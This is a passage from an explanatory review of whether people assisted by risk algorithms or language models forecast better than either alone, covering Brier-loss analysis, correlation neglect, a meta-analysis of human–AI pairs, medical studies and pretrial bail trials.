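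A general tendency to forecast too high or too low explains little of the lost accuracy. On average, participants added 2.4 percentage points to the algorithm's forecasts for Black defendants and subtracted 0.2 from those for White defendants. Adding 2.4 points to every forecast from a calibrated algorithm would reduce accuracy by less than 0.001. Most of the loss must have come from larger changes, some up and some down, that nearly cancelled out on average.

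The gap alone does not prove that the deviations were uninformed. Typical deviations of 0.2, with an average product d(y − r) of 0.0095, would also give a gap of 0.04 − 0.019 = 0.021. People who deviated this way would have useful information but overreact to it. If they cut every deviation to a quarter of its size, they would beat the algorithm by about 0.002. Researchers who have each forecast and outcome can tell which is the case by calculating the average product.

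In the second experiment, Green and Chen found that average scores were better in conditions where participants matched the algorithm's number more often (p = 0.012 for pretrial cases and 0.055 for loans). This is some indirect evidence that most deviations contained little information, but it comes from only a handful of conditions.

A single well-founded deviation can make up for many poor ones. Moving a forecast from 0.3 to a true probability of 0.9 lowers the expected squared error by 0.6², or 0.36, while an uninformed deviation of 0.15 raises it by 0.0225. Someone who makes one such correction in every 17 cases, and deviates aimlessly by 0.15 in the other 16, therefore matches the algorithm's average accuracy.

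Small corrections improve accuracy far less. Correcting a prediction of 0.3 to the true risk of 0.4 gains 0.01, which is less than a single uninformed deviation of 0.15 loses. A person who wants to beat the algorithm therefore needs facts that change the risk as much as Meehl's broken leg does.

Adjusting the algorithm's prediction cautiously also gives up little accuracy. If the algorithm predicts 0.3 and the truth is 0.9, a person who moves only halfway, to 0.6, still gets three quarters of the possible reduction in squared error. When an adjustment is uninformed, halving it removes three quarters of the squared error it adds on average.

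### Inconsistency and misplaced reliance

A judge who reads the same file on two different days may forecast a risk of 0.2 on one and 0.4 on the other. This variation is unrelated to the outcome, so its full square is added to the loss. If a judge's forecasts for a group of defendants average the correct 0.3 but typically vary by 0.15, the judge's loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, higher than if every forecast were 0.3.

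Averaging the forecasts of several people reduces the error from random variation. If the variation is independent between people, it adds one twentieth as much squared error to the average of a panel of 20 as to one person's forecast. This may be part of the reason Dressel and Farid's crowd did better than its average member. A judge sitting alone doesn't get this benefit. A fixed formula has no such variation, because it always gives the same forecast for the same data.

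There is little direct evidence on how much inconsistency contributes to the gap. McLaughlin and Spiess write that people in many studies show "noisy and biased adoption" of recommendations, which counteracts the value of the added information. To separate the noise from the bias, researchers would have to show each person the same case and forecast more than once.

People can also lose accuracy by relying on the algorithm to the same degree in every case. Suppose it gives the true probability for 90 defendants but is 0.3 too low for ten others who have just lost their homes. Raising all 100 forecasts by 0.15 increases the average loss by 0.0135, because the added loss on the 90 outweighs the reduction on the ten. A person who knows which ten forecasts are too low, and raises only those by 0.3, reduces the average loss by 0.009.

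Green and Chen tested whether people relied more on the algorithm's better forecasts, in five conditions each for a pretrial task and a loan task. They found that people did so in only one of the ten comparisons, the explanation condition for loans. In three pretrial conditions people relied less on the better forecasts, and the other six comparisons showed no significant relationship.

The grades depended on the outcomes, so the algebra above implies that people with no extra information should show no relationship between how readily they followed a forecast and its grade. The three negative results could reflect the level of the forecasts. A calibrated algorithm's low forecasts score better on average than its forecasts near 50%, so people who followed low forecasts less readily would seem to be rejecting the better ones.

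### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of all cases end badly. A judge reads the record and puts the risk at 70%, then sees that the algorithm also gives 70%. If the two forecasts came from entirely separate evidence, the combined risk would be 84%, because multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9. But if both came from the same facts in the record, the risk is still 70%.

A judge who moves to 84% in the second situation has counted the evidence twice. This deviation of about 0.145 adds 0.021 to the expected squared error. The gap in the first experiment was also 0.021, but the match is a coincidence and does not show that participants reasoned this way. Unlike random inconsistency, this error repeats from case to case, so consulting more people who make the same mistake will not remove it.

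Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. The resulting error can be much larger for rare outcomes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an algorithm each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two flags mean an 83.1% chance if the evidence is independent, but if both come from the same ambiguous shadow on an X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%.

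Double counting may also explain how participants in the 2019 experiments treated long criminal records. Green and Chen hoped that the explanation condition might prevent this double counting, but participants did no better overall in that condition than with the plain forecast.

The strongest evidence comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions the radiologists were looking for have no definitive test.

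The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, even though they moved their own probabilities towards the algorithm's. Assistance improved their diagnoses when the algorithm was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, helped the radiologists.

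Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the algorithm's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own observations. The first error alone would still have left them better off with the algorithm than without it, because moving part of the way towards a better forecast is an improvement. The second can make assistance harmful, because people may overshoot the right answer.

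### The ideal Bayesian

A Bayesian revises probabilities according to the rules of probability theory. An ideal Bayesian also knows how reliable each source is and how much evidence the sources share. On average, this person does at least as well as either source, since they could always ignore one and copy the other.

An ideal Bayesian gives sources less weight when their evidence overlaps. Suppose a person and an algorithm are equally capable and both forecast 70%. If the person already knows half of the algorithm's evidence, the right combined forecast is about 76%. It would be 84% with no overlap and 70% with complete overlap. A person who ignores overlap forecasts 84% in all three cases.

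Amin, Bennouna and colleagues use this benchmark to split the effect of assistance into two parts. For Brier loss, the improvement over the unaided person equals the value of what the algorithm adds to the person's information, minus the average squared distance between the person's assisted forecast and the ideal one. Assistance does harm when the second part is larger.

The same argument works with the algorithm as the starting point. The gap is then the person's average squared distance from the ideal forecast minus the algorithm's. A person with private information can beat the algorithm by getting closer to the ideal forecast. If the person has no private information and the algorithm makes full use of the record, the algorithm's forecast is the ideal one, and the gap is the average of d².

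The ideal participant in Green and Chen's experiments would therefore have copied nearly every forecast and tied with the algorithm. A participant who did worse failed to combine the information well, but was not necessarily irrational. A sensible person who does not know what went into the algorithm may misjudge how much its information overlaps with their own. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the algorithm worked.

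### When a more capable algorithm makes the pair less accurate

The team behind the *Bayesian Framework* has since developed a model of yes-or-no decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat evidence as a pool of separate "cues". The person has some of these cues, the algorithm has others, and they may share some. Four quantities determine how well the pair does:

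- Capability, τ, is the number of cues that the person or the algorithm has, multiplied by the strength of each cue. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%, and a capability of 2 gives 84%.
- Overlap, λ, is the share of the algorithm's cues that the person already has.
- Awareness is how much of the overlap the person recognises, from 0 for complete correlation neglect to 1 for a correct understanding.
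- Trust, β, is a multiplier on the weight that the person gives to the algorithm's evidence. A value of 1 means no discount.

For a person who completely neglects correlation, the model has three regions. In the "complementarity" region the pair is more accurate than either alone, which is synergy. In the "impairment" region the person does best without the algorithm, and in the "automation" region the algorithm does best without the person. With τ_H for the person's capability and τ_A for the algorithm's, the pair beats the person alone when

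τ_A > τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β

and beats the algorithm alone when

τ_H² + (2β − 1)τ_Hτ_A − 2βλτ_A² > 0

This table applies these formulas to a person who, working alone, is right 76% of the time and who trusts the algorithm fully. The percentages in the last three columns are the algorithm's own accuracy.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Pair is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | below 86% | above 86% |
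| 50% | never | below 82% | above 82% |
| 75% | below 69% | 69% to 78% | above 78% |
| 90% | below 74% | 74% to 77% | above 77% |
| 100% | below 76% | never (all tie at 76%) | above 76% |

When overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, a somewhat more capable algorithm can make the pair less accurate. Suppose a person has ten equally strong cues and the algorithm has one of them. When the person adds the algorithm's evidence, they count that cue twice, and the unequal weights make the ten cues only as useful as 9.3 equally weighted ones. An algorithm with three of the ten cues is more capable, but the person then counts three cues twice, which makes the ten only as useful as 8.9. In this example, the person's accuracy falls slightly, from 76% to about 75%.

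If the algorithm has all ten cues, double-counting no longer harms yes-or-no decisions, because every cue counts twice and their relative weights are correct again. The person's probabilities are still too extreme, like the judge's 84% instead of 70%, and Brier loss would penalise that. Kong and colleagues base their regions on accuracy, which doesn't measure this error.

Reducing trust in the algorithm has mixed effects. At 90% overlap, the algorithm starts to help at 71% accuracy instead of 74% when β is cut from 1 to 0.5, because the person gives less weight to the repeated evidence. But at 50% overlap, the same cut means the algorithm alone outperforms the pair once its accuracy reaches 80% instead of 82%, because the person makes less use of the algorithm's new evidence.

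It is hard to say where a court's algorithm would fall in this scheme, because overlap can't be measured by comparing lists of facts. In the model, a person who has all of the algorithm's cues is at least as accurate as the algorithm. Green and Chen's participants saw every fact that the pretrial algorithm used, but the unaided participants were much less accurate than the algorithm. The algorithm also used the relationships between those facts and past outcomes, estimated from thousands of cases, so the cues must include that knowledge too.

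### Testing the model on exam questions

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from one of two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The workers first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the language model's answer and could change their own. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of before-and-after answers from 315 workers on 389 questions.

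Overall, accuracy rose from 61.2% without help to 82.4% with it. The comparison with each language model alone was less favourable:

| Language model | Workers with its help | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Workers using GPT-4o gave the right final answer in 51 cases where the model was wrong, and a wrong final answer in 89 cases where it was right. Kong and colleagues place GPT-4o in the automation region and Llama on the boundary between automation and complementarity.

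Workers' estimated trust in the language model was 0.285 by one method and 0.254 by another, meaning that they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule instead chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's usual accuracy on that question. It adopted GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot some bad answers.

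Kong and colleagues also found no sign that workers treated the stronger of the two language models differently, after accounting for whether the worker's first answer and the model's answer were right. Each worker used only one model, so none could compare the two.

The evidence on correlation neglect is much less settled. Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect, but one of their methods estimates awareness at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest possible value. The estimates of overlap also differ. The first method gives 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, while the second, which Kong and colleagues prefer, gives 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, reversing the order of the two models.

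None of these figures is close to the level at which the model predicts harm. With trust at 0.285, even a person who completely neglected correlation would be worse off with a weak algorithm only if overlap exceeded about 86%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people gave a strong adviser too little weight, but it did not test the prediction that a more capable algorithm can make people less accurate.

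## How general the shortfall is across tasks

Workers who answered exam questions with GPT-4o's help did worse than GPT-4o alone, just as participants in the pretrial and loan experiments did worse than the risk algorithm. These few experiments might not be typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task.

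### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

A search of three databases in July 2023 covered papers in English published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified if it described an original experiment and reported the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how widely the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers yielded 370 comparisons, because many experiments had several conditions or measures. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's output.

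To compare experiments that used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = (pair's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The effect size, g, also includes a small correction for sample size. If assisted people average 66% correct, unaided people average 62%, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 8 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table shows the average effects with 95% confidence intervals.

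| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against unaided people | Pair against the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| Algorithm stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |

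On average, assistance produced augmentation but no synergy. The augmentation effect of 0.64 means that the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people, if scores follow a bell curve. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish results in which assistance helped. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone.

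The headline figure of −0.23 compares the pair with either the person or the algorithm, whichever did better alone, and that was often the person. Across all 370 comparisons, pairs scored slightly higher than the algorithm, though the interval includes zero. So assisted people tend to trail algorithms that are better than they are, but not algorithms in general.

The result in the last row is positive because synergy and augmentation are the same thing when people are stronger alone, since they are then the benchmark. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 comparisons separately, both effects were 0.39. Advice helped people in both groups, and helped them more when the algorithm was stronger, but in that group synergy also required them to outperform the algorithm.

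### Fake reviews and birds

One included paper, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), used the same design for several tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the algorithm alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the algorithm's help 69%, 4 points short of the algorithm. When the task was classifying bird pictures, the algorithm was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and assisted people 90%.

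Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the algorithm at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Malone makes the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, which also lists demand forecasting among the tasks where the algorithm alone did best.

The figures fit this suggestion. Someone who followed the algorithm on a random 78% of the hotel reviews and their own judgement on the rest would be right about 69% of the time, the same as the real participants, so there is no sign that participants chose well when to follow it. In the bird task, participants exceeded 81%, the most that any such random mixture could achieve, so they must often have recognised when the algorithm was right and they were wrong. They also had more to contribute than the hotel participants, whose own judgement was right 55% of the time, only a little better than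 guessing on a yes-or-no question.

### How much this says about risk forecasting

Most of the comparisons involved tasks unlike risk forecasting, and 164 of them used images. The task types closest to risk forecasting are those with a yes-or-no or numerical answer. Compared with the better of the person or the algorithm alone, the average effect was −0.53 for yes-or-no tasks, −0.81 for numerical tasks, and 0.11 for tasks that involved choosing among several categories. Results were also worse with simpler statistical models (−0.59) than with deep learning (−0.02).

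This suggests that the shortfall is, if anything, larger in tasks that resemble risk forecasting. But the type of answer may not be the cause, because the algorithm was probably the stronger party in most of the numerical tasks. In those tasks, the pair's average effect against the algorithm was −0.77, almost the same as against the better party. There were also only 24 comparisons of numerical tasks.

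A value of g also can't be converted into a gap in Brier reward. Even for plain accuracy, g depends on how many cases each participant judged. If participants in the hotel task differed only by luck, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 12 points after 15 reviews and 2 points after 500. The same 4-point gap would then give a g of about −0.3 after 15 reviews and −1.9 after 500. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments measured accuracy on 15 images and others on 500.

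The average is also a poor guide to any single task. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, people assisted by an algorithm beat both the people alone and the algorithm alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. A court or lender would learn more from knowing whether its algorithm forecasts better than its staff, and whether the staff have information the algorithm lacks.

### Whether feedback helps people learn when to trust an algorithm

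In the meta-analysis, explaining the algorithm's output or showing its confidence made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that participants rarely had a chance to learn from what they were shown. An explanation may show which facts the algorithm relies on, but to learn when it is reliable, people also need to see whether its answers turn out to be right.

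Berger and colleagues went back through the same 74 studies and recorded which ones told participants the correct answer during the main task. Only ten did, and these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. The typical experiment had a single session with 30 cases, and none took place in routine work. Berger and colleagues then estimated how well pairs of a person and an algorithm did compared with the better of the two alone, with and without feedback. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which contain the true average with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

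| Studies | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Across all studies, the estimated difference associated with feedback was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69), and the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. Among studies with explanations, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and the data were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered. Among studies without explanations, the data were slightly more likely if feedback did not matter.

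So explanations were associated with better results only where participants also received feedback. Even there, the estimate comes from just 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero, so the re-analysis does not establish synergy. The two groups with explanations also add up to 172 comparisons, while Vaccaro and colleagues classed only 142 as having explanations, and this difference is unexplained.

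The larger problem is that none of the 74 studies varied whether participants received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have used easier tasks or differed in other ways. When Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, the direction of the results did not change, but this cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. On the other hand, most studies reported only an average over the whole session, which would hide some of the benefit of feedback if participants improved towards the end.

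Green and Chen randomly assigned feedback in their second 2019 experiment, which is too early for the meta-analysis. The feedback eliminated nearly all the algorithm's benefit on pretrial cases and about half on loans. Berger and colleagues suggest that the findings may conflict because people learn less from noisy feedback. The correct label for a picture of a leaf shows whether the algorithm was right, but one missed court date doesn't show whether 30% was a good forecast.

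A calculation supports part of this explanation. To reliably tell a true rate of 30% from one of 40%, a participant would need to see the outcomes of about 170 defendants with the same forecast. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Green and Chen's participants saw 40 defendants in total, with a range of forecasts.

Larger errors are easier to detect. If the true risk is always 30%, then after 30 cases there is about an 84% chance that someone who always answers 50% will have a worse Brier score than an algorithm that always answers 30%. This fits Lin and colleagues' result on violent arrests, where feedback did help.

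But noise alone would explain only why feedback failed to help, not why it lowered scores. Scores fell because participants also moved their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Only two of the tasks with feedback that Berger and colleagues list, predicting recidivism and basketball games, involve uncertain events, so their overall result may be weak evidence about risk forecasting. A better test would randomly assign feedback in both a clear-cut task and an uncertain one, and score probabilities in each.

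People can also learn by practising with an algorithm. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who had AI help only during training were later 3.2 percentage points more accurate than those who never had it. Those who had help only during the task were 7.7 points more accurate than those who never had it.

### Combining two forecasts with a formula

In nearly all these experiments, people saw the algorithm's answer and decided how to use it. Alternatively, the person and the algorithm can answer separately, and a formula can combine their answers. The person then does not decide how much weight to give the algorithm, so correlation neglect cannot distort the final forecast.

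For Brier loss, the effect of taking a simple average of two forecasts is

loss of the average = (person's loss + algorithm's loss)/2 − (average squared difference between the forecasts)/4

The last term is the benefit of disagreement, which arises because averaging cancels some errors. In the first 2019 experiment, unaided people's average loss was 0.051 higher than the algorithm's. If the differences between their forecasts and the algorithm's contained no information about the outcomes, the average squared difference would also be 0.051. A simple average of the two forecasts would then have a loss about 0.013 higher than the algorithm's (0.051/2 − 0.051/4).

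People who saw the algorithm's forecast and then decided for themselves were less accurate than it by 0.021. A formula might therefore have used their judgement better than they did, but it would still have been less accurate than the algorithm. A formula can beat the algorithm only if the person's forecast adds information and the formula gives that forecast the right weight.

Tan and colleagues looked for such information in the COMPAS data, using predictions from people who had not seen the COMPAS scores. Across all defendants, the crowd's score had an AUC of 0.72 and COMPAS had an AUC of 0.71. The best weighted average of the two reached 0.74, but each figure varied by about 0.03 or 0.04 depending on which defendants were in the test set. Picking one of the two scores at random for each defendant gave 0.72 or 0.73. The weighted average did not improve balanced accuracy, which is the average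 of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly.

Someone who always knew whether to trust the crowd or COMPAS would have been right about 81% of defendants. This figure exaggerates what was possible, because with yes-or-no answers, much of the apparent room for improvement comes from knowing afterwards which source was right. COMPAS was wrong about 34.8% of defendants, and the crowd was right about fewer than half of these (15.9% of all defendants). A coin toss would be right about half of them (17.4% of all defendants), so someone who always knew whether to trust COMPAS or the coin would be right about 83% of defendants, even though the coin provides no information.

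### When the formula chooses who decides

A formula can also send each case to the person or the model, whichever seems more likely to be right, instead of averaging their answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 online participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. Their simplest rule used the model's answer when its confidence was above a threshold and the human answer otherwise. They set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested the rules on the remaining 952.

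The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best of three rules for combining them reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the model alone, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. Picking the best of three rules also slightly overstates the gain.

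The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of questions, so even perfect choices between the two would have added only about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. The rules achieved very little of that gain because the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

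Xu and colleagues also tested interaction on 122 questions about which the model was especially unsure. When participants saw its two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. This matched the model's 37.7% to within one question. But participants did so mostly by adopting correct suggestions and did little to correct the model's mistakes. Their accuracy improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

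These questions had fixed answers and the participants were not experts, so the study is better evidence of how hard it is to decide whom to trust than of how much a judge or doctor could add to a risk forecast.

### Clinicians and models

Some medical studies test people with more expertise. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) brings together 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six clinical settings and scores them by Brier reward. In all six settings, assisted clinicians did better than unaided clinicians but worse than the model.

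In one melanoma study, assistance raised clinicians' average reward by 0.084, but they still scored 0.021 below the model. The standard error of that gap was 0.011, so chance could explain it, but the same pattern appeared in every setting, which is less likely to be due to chance. These studies test judgements about cases with an established true label, so they are closer to diagnosis than to forecasting.

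Experts assisted by an algorithm can outperform it when they are already more accurate than it on their own. *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict the Risk of Rupture of Intracranial Aneurysms*, a review of 20 studies, cites one in which a model had an AUC of 0.85, an expert 0.88 and the expert with the model's help 0.95. This synergy fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, but it is a single result.

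Comparable evidence on world events is scarce. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses two collections of geopolitical forecasts, but in one of them the people did not see any model's predictions. That collection therefore cannot be used to measure the gap between assisted forecasters and a model, though it can be used to test a formula for combining forecasts.

A treatment trial for people who self-harm comes closer to the situation in court, because the clinicians made predictions about patients they were treating. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports that the clinicians correctly predicted whether self-injury would be absent for 63% of patients, and a random forest did so for 67%. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model gave 65%, which was not a detectable improvement. The clinicians' confidence was unrelated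 to their accuracy, so it would not have helped anyone decide when to trust them. However, with only about 130 patients, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from adding the clinicians' predictions.

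## Evidence from judges and caseworkers at work

Unlike most participants in these experiments, judges and caseworkers have experience with real cases and know facts that the algorithm lacks. But their decisions are harder to score than participants' forecasts, because the decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court, which limits both tests of judges and the training of bail models. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Similarly, if a child-welfare office doesn't investigate a call, it may never learn whether the child was in danger.

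Private information makes the problem worse. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants with similar records. The judge releases 80 of them and detains the other 20 because of things she heard in court. Eight of the 80 miss their court date. The table gives three possibilities for the 20 she detained.

| Judge's private information | Released defendants who missed court | Detained defendants who would have missed court | Rate if she had released all 100 |
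|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18% |
| Worthless | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10% |
| Misleading | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 8% |

The court's records are the same in all three rows. A researcher who looks only at released defendants will conclude that 10% of defendants would miss court dates if the judge followed the algorithm. That estimate is much too favourable to the algorithm in the first row, because the judge had detained many of the people it wrongly rated as safe. It is slightly too harsh in the last row. Without further assumptions, the records show only that the rate for all 100 is between 8% and 28%.

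Officials' goals also make overrides hard to interpret. A judge may detain someone the algorithm recommends releasing because she thinks he is riskier than his score suggests, or because she agrees with the score but is less willing to take chances than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off. Only overrides made for the first reason are evidence of her skill at forecasting.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

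Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how much crime an algorithm's release decisions could prevent. To handle the missing outcomes, they used differences between judges. When a court assigns cases roughly at random, strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants but release different shares of them.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. Researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can calculate how many would have missed court if the algorithm had detained the ten it rated riskiest. If six of those ten missed court, then 12 of the other 80 did. The algorithm would then have released as many people as the strict judge, with 12 missing court instead of 15.

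This comparison uses only known outcomes, so it can test extra detentions but not the release of anyone the lenient judge detained. It also assumes that the lenient judge's ten detentions were not unusually well chosen, since they count toward the algorithm's results.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The PSA scores the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the county's tolerance for risk, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

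The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided the other half without them. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call the results interim.

| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
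| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not the judge saw the recommendation, while the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36%.

A judge can make two errors. A miss is a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear or commits a crime. A needless cash bail is one for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can count only the misses, but the random assignment lets them work out whether the PSA led to more or fewer needless cash bails.

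Suppose 75 of every 100 people would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment makes this figure about the same in the assisted and unaided groups. If the unaided judge gives signature bonds to 60 of those 75 and the assisted judge to 58, the assisted judge has imposed two more needless cash bails per 100 people. The true figure is unknown, but if it were 85, the difference would still be two.

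Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect of the PSA on misses, needless cash bails or total errors, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. With the PSA, the judge's decisions matched its recommendation slightly more often.

One possible reason is that the judge had learned from the PSA and applied the lessons to cases without it. Participants in Green and Chen's second experiment seem to have learned from earlier forecasts in this way. If the judge did too, the trial would understate the benefit of assistance. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the analysis to first arrests to make this less likely, and they cite earlier evidence that one case did not influence the next.

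### The PSA on its own

The PSA's recommendation never took effect automatically in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how the PSA would have performed on its own. When the judge and the PSA agreed, they made the same errors. When the judge gave a signature bond against the PSA's advice, the researchers could see what happened. The only uncertain cases were those where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond.

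A rough calculation for the 943 unaided cases shows how this works. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. Suppose 5% of these people, or about ten, were arrested for a violent crime, the same rate as in the whole sample. The judge would have been wrong about ten and the PSA about 185. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. Even if the PSA was right about all 89, it would have made 86 more errors than the judge (185 − 10 − 89). For new crimes of any kind, which had a rate of 25%, the difference is only eight.

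Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for all three outcomes, following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bails than the unassisted judge imposed, with no clear difference in misses. If both errors count equally, the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher only for violent crime. The results were much the same when they compared the PSA with the assisted judge.

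Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied ℓ, the cost of a needless cash bail relative to a miss:

error cost = misses + ℓ × needless cash bails

The unaided judge was reliably better than the PSA when ℓ was at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for violent crime. The violent crime result therefore holds even if failing to prevent a violent crime is almost three times as bad as a needless cash bail. Below these thresholds, the evidence does not favour either. The PSA alone was not reliably better than the judge at any value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100.

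This is weaker evidence against the PSA's scores than against its recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge imposed it on about 25%, so an overly strict cut-off could explain much of the difference in needless cash bail. A county could use the same scores and recommend cash bail only for the riskiest quarter. The published comparison does not show how that rule would perform against the judge.

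Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in which showing the judge the PSA would help. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missed court dates and new crimes were fairly high and the PSA flagged a risk of violence. That rule would have reduced the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from Meta, and asked it for a bail decision in each case. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and produced more needless cash bails.

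The trial measures the judge's choice of bond, which does not by itself determine whether someone goes free. Some people pay cash bail and leave, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities want to hold them. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a second randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, adds that a person may also stay in jail for detoxification or a psychiatric evaluation.

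### The overrides of 62 judges

To separate skill from strictness, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 83%, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 83% with the lowest risk scores. The measure is

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

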